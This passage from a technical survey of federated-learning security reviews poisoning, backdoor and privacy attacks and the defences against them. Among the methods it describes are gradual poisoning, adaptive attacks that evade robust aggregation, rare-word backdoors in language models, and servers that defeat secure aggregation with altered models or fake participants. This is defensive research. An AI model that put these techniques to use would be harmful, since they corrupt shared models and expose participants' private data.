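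Memory helps only if the server can recognise participants from one round to the next. If different participants may be hostile in each round, Karimireddy and colleagues' negative result applies to every method. They suggest registering participants in advance. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) similarly concludes that a defence that tracks each participant's drift works only if attackers cannot change identity. A consortium can easily meet this condition, unlike a phone system where each device appears only once, without a persistent name.

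### Slowly changing what counts as normal

Some defences learn from experience what normal behaviour looks like, and a patient attacker can target that learning too. This kind of attack predates federated learning. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) called it a boiling frog strategy, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water.

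Nelson (2010) gives the fullest account in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. He studied a detector for floods of hostile traffic on Abilene, an American research network. The detector was retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding any periods it had flagged. An attacker could send junk traffic along a route so that a later flood on that route would seem normal.

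Without this preparation, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of floods. To raise that to 50 per cent within one week, the attacker had to increase traffic on the affected links by about 18 per cent. The attacker could get the same result in three weeks by increasing traffic by 5 per cent a week. That compounds to about 16 per cent, so the main advantage of the slower attack was avoiding a sudden jump. The comparison is rough because Nelson used real traffic for the one-week attack and simulated traffic for the slower one.

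Gradual poisoning does not always work. Nelson also tested ANTIDOTE, a detector designed to be less sensitive to outliers. When traffic grew by 2 per cent a week, fewer than 20 per cent of floods evaded ANTIDOTE after ten weeks, compared with more than half for the original detector. When traffic grew faster, the attacker's success rose for a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE excluded more and more of the junk traffic from its training data.

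A server that judges updates against those of recent rounds has a similar weakness, although honest participants continually pull its baseline back towards normal. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) acknowledges that its own defence, which checks how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, would be ineffective against small changes spread over more than 50 rounds. In preliminary tests, adding up the changes revealed slow poisoning after about 20 rounds but caused more false alarms. A long training run therefore needs separate alarms for sudden and gradual attacks.

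### Adjusting to the defence

Over many rounds, an attacker can also learn how the server responds. *FLTrust* (2020) tests its defence against attackers who know its rule and design their updates to do the most damage under it. In a long training run, an attacker may not need to know the rule at the start. PoisonedFL checks whether the shared model has recently moved in the direction the attack has been pushing it. If it has not, the server has probably filtered out the false updates, so the attack becomes weaker and less conspicuous.

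With this method, PoisonedFL overcame eight defences without knowing which one the server used. One was designed to detect participants whose updates were inconsistent over time, but PoisonedFL's updates were consistent by design. The researchers then built a defence to detect participants whose updates pushed in exactly the same direction every round. The attack evaded it by varying a small part of the direction, and lost little of its effect.

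The main experiments assumed one fake participant for every five genuine ones, which is hard to achieve where fake identities are hard to create. An attacker with a single phone would also take part in too few rounds to learn much from the server's reactions. A member of a small consortium can observe those reactions in every round, so the ability to adapt is one of the clearest advantages an insider gains over many rounds.

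### Good conduct before an attack

In reputation schemes, the server keeps a score for each participant from round to round. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), everyone starts with the highest score, 1, and the server is more likely to select participants with higher scores. If the model's error rises too much after a round, the server multiplies the score of everyone who took part by a penalty factor below 1. After a successful round, it multiplies the scores by a recovery factor slightly above 1, up to the maximum.

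If the penalty factor is 0.5 and the recovery factor is 1.1, a participant that causes one bad round sees its score fall from 1 to 0.5 and needs eight good rounds to return to 1. An attacker could therefore spoil every ninth round it joins and begin each attack with a perfect score. A harsher penalty would make the attacker wait longer between attacks, but it would also punish honest participants who happened to be in the same round. Over many rounds, random selection should separate the attacker from honest participants, because only the attacker is present in every round it spoils.

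In a cross-silo federation where everyone takes part in every round, all scores rise and fall together, so they cannot be used to identify who is responsible. A backdoor that leaves the general error unchanged brings no penalty in either kind of federation.

Other schemes score each update separately, which solves the problem of shared blame but still lets an attacker choose when to attack. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out that an attacker might behave well to gain trust and attack later, or that colluding participants might give one another good marks if the scheme relies on peer grading. If the server also gives trusted participants more weight, an attacker that first behaves well can do more damage later. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes hostile participants that disconnect and return with a new strategy. If they can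 also return under a new name, they escape their bad scores.

### When most participants are hostile

Once hostile participants form a majority, a server that receives only updates has no general way to tell which group is honest. FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates and treats the smallest group as hostile, would reject the honest participants in that case. Defences against a hostile majority need some source of trust other than the updates.

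In FLTrust, the server trains on a small set of clean data and gives more weight to updates that resemble its own result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *MUDGUARD* that a server with data like the participants' own defeats the purpose of federated learning. This objection is strong for private medical records but weaker where suitable public data exists, although a small public collection may not represent unusual patients.

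MUDGUARD groups similar updates, combines each group separately and returns a different model to each, so it doesn't have to decide who is honest. If seven of ten hospitals send false updates and the grouping works, the three honest ones still receive a model trained only on one another's updates. In tests on images, its accuracy averaged about 0.8 per cent below that of ordinary training without attackers, and backdoors worked in at most 5 per cent of cases. These results held even against an attack designed to defeat MUDGUARD.

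To keep updates private, MUDGUARD replaces the single server with at least three, most of which must follow the protocol. For one image model, this increased the time per round from 24 to 48 seconds and communication from 758 to 5,909 megabytes. Honest participants must also send updates similar enough to be grouped together. A hospital with unusual patients might be left to train alone, and an attacker whose false updates stay close to the honest ones could remain in the honest group.

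Separate models are useful when each participant wants its own model, as the drug companies in MELLODDY did. A keyboard company that has to install the same model on every phone would still need to decide which group to trust.

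## How much damage do hostile participants do under realistic conditions?

Many published attacks on federated learning need a large share of hostile participants, and researchers disagree about whether these attacks threaten real systems. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that the research had exaggerated the danger. Two of its four authors worked at Google. The paper studied attacks that lower a model's general accuracy and did not cover backdoors. Later work supports its argument better for large phone systems than for small federations.

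### How many participants could an attacker control?

The studies that Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise typically simulated 50 to 100 participants and made 20 to 50 per cent of them hostile. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much lower limits realistic for phone systems: 0.1 per cent of participants for attackers who falsify data and 0.01 per cent for attackers who falsify updates. Falsifying updates is harder because the attacker must break into the phone's software. Both limits are estimates based on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of hijacked phones.

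Much of the argument is about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware scans and device checks, and pay engineers to keep the false training code working as the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a botnet's owner could make money more directly through bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10 per cent of the phones, but would probably also control the server.

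The cost also depends on how many phones train the model. At $25 each, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. But the Japanese keyboard model described earlier drew on 35.5 million phones, and 0.01 per cent of those, or 3,550 phones, would cost about $89,000. The engineers might cost more than the phones. Such a sum would probably deter a fraudster with easier targets, but not a government that wanted to influence what a keyboard suggests.

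*XFED* (2026) raises a different objection, that an attacker can take over many devices without paying for each one by spreading malware, exploiting a flaw in a widely used app or tampering with a software update. In its proposed attack, each hijacked device produces its own false updates without contacting the others, so the attacker has less to coordinate. Shejwalkar and colleagues had judged that compromising a popular app would be costly. How often such a takeover would reach 0.01 per cent of a federation, let alone 10 per cent, remains a matter of judgement.

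### Accuracy with plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three tasks, with 34,000 simulated participants for handwriting, 1,000 for small photographs and 5,000 for shopping records. The server picked 25 or 50 participants per round and averaged their updates without any defence. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% hostile | False updates, 0.01% hostile |
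|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Earlier papers claimed that a single hostile participant could stop a model from learning at all under plain averaging. These losses are much smaller, although losing ten points on handwriting would matter to anyone using the model. The paper's results section gives different losses for the handwriting task, about 5 points for false data and 2 for false updates, without explaining the discrepancy.

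The results for false updates also depend on how the researchers scored each run. Their attacker multiplied its update by an enormous number, so one turn was enough to ruin the model. But they used the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, including those before the attacker's first turn. With 50 participants per round and 0.01 per cent of all participants hostile, that turn comes after about 200 rounds on average, in a run of 500. The score therefore measures the best model an operator could recover by saving every version, even though the final model might be useless.

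Larger rounds would remove most of this protection. A round of 50 has a 0.5 per cent chance of including at least one hostile participant. A Gboard round of 6,500 phones would have a 48 per cent chance, so the attacker would probably ruin the model within the first few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false updates did more harm under plain averaging when each round had more participants.

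### What simple limits achieve

With norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a set length, accuracy fell by less than one point in most of the tests, even when 1 per cent of participants were hostile. That share is ten times the proposed limit for false data and a hundred times the limit for false updates.

Two more elaborate rules did no better at these shares. Trimmed averaging discards the highest and lowest values of each weight, and Multi-Krum repeats Krum's selection several times and averages the chosen updates. Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000, while norm bounding needs one measurement per update.

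Capping the number of records each participant may use also helped. In the main handwriting tests, each hostile participant trained on 20,000 false records, while an honest one had about 20 real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard 100 times the average as a realistic maximum, because a phone cannot process more in the time available. Under that cap, when up to 1 per cent of participants were hostile, false data had a negligible effect on the handwriting and photograph tasks, even with plain averaging.

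The researchers also extended training to 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of participants sending false updates throughout. Multi-Krum and trimmed averaging lost no accuracy. Norm bounding lost less than 5 points of accuracy, since small false updates in one direction can still add up.

### Backdoors with few hostile participants

A backdoor changes only a few of the model's answers, so a defence that protects general accuracy may not stop it. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that the success of backdoor attacks depended largely on the share of hostile participants, and that norm bounding with a little added noise made the attacks less successful without harming the model's overall performance.

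Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, designed a backdoor that survives norm bounding better than an older attack. Their attacker uses its own data to simulate several future rounds of honest training, then chooses the update whose backdoor will still work after them. In one test, the attacker sent 100 of the run's 20,000 updates, at random times during the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the older attack. The new attack did not defeat the other defences the researchers tried, and the attacker's share of the updates, 0.5 per cent, was 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

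Attackers can backdoor a language model with fewer hostile updates by targeting rare words. The model stores a set of numbers for each word, and honest training hardly changes the numbers for a word that almost nobody uses. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers and altered only the numbers for those strings. With 0.1 per cent of participants hostile, the backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time on the simple task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. It still worked under norm bounding, though less well. Making a model generate a sentence of the attacker's choice required 3 to 5 per cent of participants to be hostile.

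This simulation had only 100 participants, so a hostile share of 0.1 per cent would be a tenth of a participant. Yoo and Kwak therefore had one hostile participant join every hundredth round, as one of the ten participants in that round. In a phone system with thousands of participants per round, the same share would mean a few hostile updates in almost every round, each heavily diluted by the other updates. The experiment does not show whether a backdoor would form as easily under those conditions.

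### Which backdoors survive realistic training?

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under the favourable conditions common in research and under more realistic ones. Under the realistic conditions, participants had uneven data, slow devices did less training and poor connections stopped some updates from arriving. The researchers simulated 100 participants, made 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 per cent of them hostile, and had the server draw ten at random in each round. The six tasks covered images, text and tables. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for the rest. The server used plain averaging with no defence.

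Earlier studies often reported a backdoor's success rate in the final round only. Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of the training run and measure how much it varies. If a backdoor works 90, 10, 80 and 20 per cent of the time in four successive rounds, its final-round score is 20 per cent, but it would have been 80 per cent if training had stopped one round earlier. The average is 50 per cent and the standard deviation is 35 points, so an attacker would have reason not to rely on the backdoor.

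Under favourable conditions, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the tasks. The realistic conditions produced a more mixed picture, which the researchers present in graphs without exact figures:

| Task | Results under realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| Hospital records (Texas100) | EdgeCase stayed effective; DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin were much weaker |
| Shopping records (Purchase100) | DBA did well at one hostile share but ruined the model's accuracy there; Replace mostly failed |
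| Photographs (CIFAR10) | Several attacks still worked well, but some varied greatly between rounds |
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | Some successful attacks varied greatly between rounds |
| Film reviews and news (IMDB, AGNews) | Several attacks still worked well, the strongest with little loss of accuracy |

The way each attack works suggests some reasons. EdgeCase plants its backdoor in unusual inputs that honest participants rarely have, so their training is less likely to remove it. DBA divides its trigger among several hostile participants, and random selection often separates them. Replace enlarges the false update until it outweighs the others, but Chen and colleagues rule out such enlargement as too conspicuous. A larger share of hostile participants did not always make an attack stronger or steadier.

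The realistic conditions differ from the favourable ones in data, devices and connections at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these weakened an attack. Uneven data can help hide false updates from robust aggregation, which the server here did not use.

Chen and colleagues also implemented attacks on general accuracy (they count nine but list ten), but they publish no results for them. Their study therefore does not test the main finding of Shejwalkar and colleagues. The two teams also disagree about what share of hostile participants is realistic. The lowest share Chen and colleagues use, 1 per cent, is ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for false data, and the highest, 10 per cent, is a thousand times their limit for false updates. In a simulation of 100 participants, 1 per cent is the smallest share possible.

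### What platforms offer by default

Of the 14 platforms on Chen and colleagues' list, only Flower, IBM's platform and Alibaba's FederatedScope have robust aggregation. The other 11 have no stated defence against poisoning. Five of those are only research simulators, but organisations can use the other six for real training.

Some of these platforms may still have partial protection, because nine of the 11 offer differential privacy. Systems that use it to hide a participant's contribution usually limit the length of each update before adding noise, which has much the same effect as norm bounding. This helps only if the operator switches differential privacy on and applies it to whole participants. If it is applied to single records inside a participant's own software, a participant who replaces that software can avoid the limit.

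Researchers also give conflicting accounts of whether operators limit the size of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues state that real applications use only plain averaging, while Wen and colleagues describe norm bounding, which sets such a limit, as widely adopted in industry. The reassuring results for large phone systems depend on some limit, and an organisation that installs a platform and keeps its default settings may not have one.

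### An attack that uses only real data

In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) tried to design an attack that works within realistic limits. Their hostile participants train on real, correctly labelled records, but keep choosing the ones that are hardest for the model. The model fits these records well and gets worse at the rest.

One simulation had 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round. Under plain averaging, accuracy on small photographs fell from 59.1 to 39.8 per cent when 10 per cent of participants were hostile, and by 8.6 points when 5 per cent were. With 10 per cent hostile, trimmed averaging, Krum and FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own clean data, limited the drop to between 9 and 10 points.

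Liu and colleagues cite *Back to the Drawing Board* for their realistic settings but allow up to 10 per cent of participants to be hostile, which is 100 times the limit that paper sets for attacks using false data. Their results therefore don't show that the attack would work against a large phone system. They are more relevant to a federation of ten hospitals, where one hostile hospital makes up 10 per cent of participants and an audit of its records would find nothing false.

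Tests of defences can also mislead, by understating the danger from hostile participants. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found that around 30 per cent of the defence studies they surveyed used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are unusually hard to poison. About 40 per cent tested their defence only against simplistic attacks. Two of these researchers have also accused attack studies of exaggerating the danger.

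### Losses that nobody notices

A small fall in accuracy can do harm for a long time because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model would have been without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85 per cent accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78 to 82 per cent with one. The operator might assume that the model can do no better. They suggest that a company might poison a rival's model in this way, since even a few points could give it an advantage. By that standard, the two points lost to false data in their handwriting test are not trivial.

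Average accuracy can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a hospital model handles 100,000 patients, 100 of whom have a rare disease, and an attack makes it wrong about all 100. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The operator would notice only by testing the model separately on those patients, and it may not have enough of their records to do so. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often a backdoor succeeds, but an operator can do that only if it already knows the trigger.

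### When one member is a tenth of the federation

The limits of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are of little use in a small federation. In a group of ten, a single hostile member makes up 10 per cent of the participants and takes part in every round. The risk then depends on whether any member will turn hostile or lose control of its computers.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only one kind of attack on cross-silo federations, in which a small share of the organisations' customers or patients supplied false data. They simulated 50 organisations that trained on their customers' or patients' records and all took part in every round. The attack had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the hostile customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. The researchers attribute this to honest customers far outnumbering hostile ones within each organisation in the first case, and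 to honest organisations far outnumbering affected ones in the second.

The researchers did not test false updates from the member organisations because they consider such an attack impractical. Members have signed contracts, so a dishonest one would risk legal action. Members also employ professionals to maintain their systems, and an outsider would have to break in and stay long enough to interfere with training. The researchers distinguish such an intrusion from ordinary data breaches, which they describe as brief and capable only of stealing information.

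That distinction is too simple, because ransomware alters an organisation's systems. The hospital attacks described earlier show that intruders sometimes get into professionally maintained systems. A single member can also do serious harm, as the largest of ten simulated hospitals did when it reversed the outcomes in its records.

As a federation grows, each member has less influence if the server limits the size of updates. But a larger federation may have to admit smaller organisations with fewer security staff, or members it cannot bind by contract. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not measure how maintenance or the deterrent effect of contracts changes as a federation grows.

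### Attacks on real federations

None of these studies identifies a poisoning attack on a federation in everyday use. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions open-source prototypes in which two or three hostile participants skew the shared model, but these are demonstrations. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, covers healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. Its abstract refers to documented incidents but names none. News reports and incident databases may contain cases that researchers have not cited.

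Attacks may be rare, which would be consistent with the argument about botnet costs. They may also go undetected. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that developers are poorly placed to detect poisoning because they cannot see the data at each site. Secure aggregation also hides individual updates, and a successful backdoor leaves ordinary test results almost unchanged. An operator that discovers an attack may prefer not to disclose it.

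An absence of reported attacks is weak evidence of low risk if most attacks go undetected. Suppose 50 federations each ran for two years and none reported an attack. If every attack would have been detected and reported, a yearly risk above about 3 per cent per federation would be hard to reconcile with that record, because the chance of seeing no reports would be below 5 per cent. If only one attack in ten would have been detected and reported, the same record would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 30 per cent.

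## What breaks when a curious party starts to cheat?

An attacker can send a false update to learn private information as well as to damage the model. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious participants as saboteurs whose false updates do not directly infringe on privacy. Experiments going back to 2018 contradict this. A server can gain even more than a participant by cheating, because it chooses who takes part and which model each participant trains.

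### Provoking a reaction from other participants

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, compared passive and active membership inference. Their active attacker uses the method described earlier: it makes the shared model worse on the record it is asking about and watches whether another participant's training corrects it. To do so, it changes the weights W to

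W + γ × ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's error on that record and γ sets the size of the step. The attacker can repeat the step in every round and test many records at once.

Each test federation had four participants. The table gives the percentage of records that the attacker classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The active server's figures are for its most effective method.

| Data | Participant, passive | Participant, active | Server, passive | Server, active |
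|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (AlexNet model) | 73.1 | 76.3 | 85.1 | 92.1 |
| Photographs (DenseNet model) | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 87.3 |
| Hospital records | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 71.7 |
| Shopping records | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |

The server saw individual updates because these federations did not use secure aggregation. In its most effective attack, it also isolated the target by withholding the other participants' contributions. The target's model then fitted only the target's own data and retained more information about that data.

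Cheating raised a participant's score by 3 to 5 points and the server's by 5 to 10. The active tests used only 200 records each, so chance could explain a difference of three points, but cheating produced the higher score in all eight comparisons. For a participant, position mattered more than cheating, since a server that only watched did at least as well on every task as a participant that cheated.

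These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew thousands of the training records and used them to train its classifier. The federations were also very small. In a separate test, a passive participant's score fell from 89.0 per cent with two participants to 67.2 per cent with five. Nasr and colleagues did not report how the active attack performs with more participants, so how well it would work in a federation of a hundred is unknown.

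### Holding back training to see more

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a "maliciously curious" participant that wants to reconstruct other participants' images. It subtracts one version of the shared model from the next to find the combined update, then applies gradient inversion to that update. A neural network trained in advance helps it generate plausible images. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the models that the server sends to everyone.

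Images are usually easier to reconstruct while a model is still poorly trained, so the attacker also poisons the model to hold back training. Yue and colleagues simulated ten participants and compared three ways of doing this with an attacker that only listens:

| Attacker's update | Final accuracy, handwritten digits | Final accuracy, pictures of clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (only listens) | 81.4% | 72.5% |
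| Random noise | 68.5% | 56.6% |
| Backdoor | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| Its own update, reversed | 48.1% | 46.7% |

Poisoning made the reconstructions more accurate, but the gains from the backdoor were modest. After ten rounds, the typical error per pixel for digits fell from 0.291 to 0.278 with one common method of setting the model's initial weights, and from 0.277 to 0.247 with another. For clothes, it fell from 0.392 to 0.388 with the first method and from 0.336 to 0.323 with the second. Reversing the update tended to help the attacker most, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 81 to 48 per cent, which would be hard for an operator to miss.

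Some defences made the attack more effective. Krum, for example, keeps only one participant's update, so the next shared model reveals that update unmixed with others. When participants added noise for differential privacy, stronger noise made reconstruction easier in the first 20 rounds because it slowed training, though it could protect participants better later on. The researchers report that an ill-chosen defence can improve the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent. But a suitable defence can help. In the clothes task, using the median made reconstruction harder when the attacker reversed its updates.

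The paper's mathematical analysis supports the attack less well than the experiments do. It shows that an upper limit on the reconstruction error can rise as training progresses, but not that the error itself rises. The researchers also expect the attack to weaken as more participants join, but their main experiments used only ten.

### When the server sends different models

Secure aggregation hides each update, but the server supplies the model from which participants calculate their updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can exploit this by sending the genuine model to one target and altered models to everyone else. The altered models make the others produce updates of zero, whatever data they hold.

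In the earlier example, the three hospitals' weighted updates were −100, 0 and 600. If the server sends altered models to the first two, both their updates become 0. The masks still cancel, and the sum is 600, the third hospital's own update. The server can now try to reconstruct that hospital's records as if secure aggregation were not there.

A cheating server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. The security proofs assume that the server cannot influence honest participants' inputs, but in federated learning it can do so by sending them altered models. Larger rounds offer no protection, because the server can easily send altered models to all participants, however many there are.

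A less conspicuous version manipulates only a tiny part of the model, such as two weights among millions. The target's training changes these weights only if its data has a property the server is looking for, such as containing a certain record. Everyone else's training leaves them unchanged. The server checks those positions in the summed update to learn whether the target's data has the property, and can use the rest of the update for normal training.

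### Can participants recognise an altered model?

Members of a small consortium could easily detect inconsistent models by emailing each other a short digital fingerprint of the model each received. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends checking that everyone has the same model. This check is harder for phones because, as Avent and colleagues point out, they have no clear way to set up secure connections with one another without relying on the server.

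Matching fingerprints show only that everyone received the same model. The server could still send everyone a model altered so that updates reveal more about individual records. Some early attacks did this by adding layers to the model. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) notes that when a model arrives with layers missing from the participant's own copy of the program, common machine-learning software either reports an error or ignores those layers.

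Later attacks change only the weights, but they can still leave unusual patterns in them. One attack gives every neuron in a layer the same weights but a different activation threshold, so that records activate different numbers of neurons. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce identical weights throughout a layer.

Another test checks whether one record dominates the update. For each layer, it divides the size of the largest contribution by the combined size of the others, then takes the highest result across layers. If four records contribute 3 each, the ratio is 3 / 9, or about 0.33. If they contribute 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9 / 3 = 3, well above the warning level of 1. But Wang and Li found that the ratio stayed close to zero for an attack that recovers many records at once, because no record dominates.

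In the attacks that are hardest to detect, an optimisation program chooses the altered weights. One of these, SEER, trains the altered model together with a secret decoder and can recover an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation, a model component that federations often avoid, and on participants taking only one training step per round. They conclude that known attacks cannot be both highly effective and well hidden under realistic conditions.

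*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) examines SEER and three other recent attacks. They report that participants can detect all four by looking for improbable weights and unusual changes in the model's error. They also criticise Wang and Li's detector for monitoring a fixed list of layers. Their own method assumes that each participant has kept its local model from the last round it joined, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier model to keep.

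A detector is useful only if it runs in software that the attacker does not control. A hospital can install its own software, but a phone owner relies on an app written by the company that runs the server. A detector in that app may stop an intruder on the server but not the company itself.

### Secure aggregation with a cheating server

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes one version of its protocol for honest-but-curious parties and another for parties that cheat. Both use the shared and private masks described earlier. Each participant generates the two kinds of mask from two secrets, then splits each secret into shares and distributes them among the participants. Any t shares of a secret are enough to rebuild it.

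At the end of a round, the server announces who has dropped out. The remaining participants then send it shares of the secret behind each missing participant's shared masks and shares of the secret behind each remaining participant's private mask. If the server obtained t shares of both secrets for the same participant, it could remove all the masks from that participant's update.

When everyone follows the protocol, the server learns only the sum as long as fewer than t participants pass it what they know. A cheating server can also lie about who has dropped out. It might tell some participants that a hospital is missing and others that it is present, in order to collect both kinds of share. The active version therefore requires

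2t > n + n_C

where n is the number of participants and n_C is the number who collude with the server.

This condition works together with an added consistency check. Each participant signs the list of remaining participants that the server sent it, and releases its shares only after seeing at least t valid signatures on the same list. An honest participant signs one list, but a colluder can sign two. Two conflicting lists can therefore collect at most

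(n − n_C) + 2 × n_C = n + n_C

signatures between them. They need 2t, which the condition puts out of reach.

With 100 participants and a cheating server that has no accomplices, twice the threshold must exceed 100, so the lowest safe threshold is 51. Bonawitz and colleagues set it at 67 to allow for up to a third of participants colluding with the server. With 33 colluders, the server could collect 133 signatures across two lists but would need 134. A 34th colluder would give it the missing signature.

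The same conditions give the limits for other thresholds:

| Threshold t | Most colluders if all parties follow the protocol | Most colluders if they and the server cheat | Dropouts the round can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 67 | 66 | 33 | 33 |
| 80 | 79 | 59 | 20 |

Raising the threshold protects against more colluders, but the round fails if fewer participants than the threshold remain, so a phone system that loses many connections cannot set it very high. The server also still learns the sum of the updates, which can expose an individual update. With a threshold of 51 and 50 passive colluders, 49 of the 50 honest participants could drop out without stopping the round. The server could then subtract the colluders' updates from the sum to find the remaining honest update. With a threshold of 67 and 33 colluders, the sum always includes at least 34 honest updates.

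The signatures offer no protection if the server can invent the keys that verify them. Since all messages pass through the server, it could impersonate every other participant to one victim and collect all the victim's shares. The active version prevents this with a public key infrastructure, which records each participant's signing key. Without it, participants must trust the server to pass on the first set of keys honestly.

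Ten drug companies could exchange keys when they sign their contract, but millions of phones need someone to run a register of keys. If the server's operator runs it, participants have to trust the operator again. The researchers estimate that the protocol's added security adds little computing time, although they measured only the passive version.

### Surrounding one person with fakes

A register of keys stops the server from impersonating a real participant, but not from registering fake ones. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that places one real participant, the target, in a round with fakes. If all the fakes send zeros, the sum is the target's update. In a round of 100, the server would control 99 participants, three times the 33 that a threshold of 67 allows.

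The attack also weakens distributed differential privacy, in which each participant adds only part of the noise and relies on the others for the rest. Suppose 100 participants are meant to add noise with a combined standard deviation of σ, so each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ / √100, or σ / 10. If the other 99 are fake participants that add none, the target's update has only a tenth of the intended noise. Boenisch and colleagues used altered model weights to reconstruct both images and text in their experiments.

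The server can still produce a useful model because it needs to cheat in only a few rounds, for example 10 out of 3,000. A few employees might manage this without their company's knowledge, since two or three people can typically approve a change to a company's code, according to research cited by Boenisch and colleagues. Each malicious round exposes one target, so the attack is better suited to spying on selected people than to collecting data en masse.

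Operators can add devices of their own. For a research project, Google researchers added 189 to Gboard's training, alongside real users' phones. But to make one user's phone the only real one in a round of 6,500, an operator would need 6,499 fakes, unless it also made the round smaller.

A server may not need fake phones if it knows which real ones an attacker has hijacked. Avent and colleagues point out that it could select those phones on purpose. Suppose attackers control 0.01 per cent of a million phones, which is 100 phones. Random selection would almost never put more than one or two of them in a round of 100, but the server could place 99 of them in a round with one target.

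*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that secure aggregation cannot withstand a fully malicious server unless a trusted outsider checks what the server does. Secure aggregation still protects participants from an intruder who can read what reaches the server but cannot change what it does, so the paper goes too far when it adds that people who already trust the server have no need for federated learning. Boenisch and colleagues advise people who expect the server itself to cheat either to add enough noise to protect themselves without relying on others, which makes the model less accurate, or not to take part.

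A consortium with a fixed list of members is harder for a dishonest server to attack. In a federation of ten hospitals that know one another, the server cannot add nine strangers unnoticed. To target one hospital, it would have to recruit or hijack the others.

### Masks also hide poisoned updates

Secure aggregation causes a different problem when the server is honest and a participant cheats. Suppose the first of the three hospitals falsely reports a weight of −28, which changes its weighted update from −100 to −3,100. With its masks added, it sends −2,150, while the others send 150 and −500 as before. The server gets a total of −2,500, which lowers the model's weight to 0.5. The server can see that the total is wrong, but real masks would hide which hospital caused it.

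Bonawitz and colleagues suggest discarding an obviously malformed result and repeating the round with different participants. That is easy with millions of phones, but a consortium of hospitals has no spare members, so it would have to repeat the round while leaving out one member at a time. If leaving out the first hospital raises the total from −2,500 to 600, that hospital is the culprit and its update must have been −3,100. But the same subtraction would expose the update of every honest hospital left out during the search.

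*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging small groups instead. Participants combine their updates in changing groups of three, and the server tests how each group's result affects the model. A participant who is repeatedly in harmful groups becomes a suspect. The paper reports more than 95 per cent accuracy in locating malicious participants, with no more than 5 per cent of honest ones wrongly accused. However, the malicious participants in its tests attacked in every round, and one that attacked only occasionally would leave fewer clues.

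### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A participant can use one to show that every number in its masked update lies within an agreed range, or that the update's norm is within a set limit. The server can then reject oversized updates without reading any of them.

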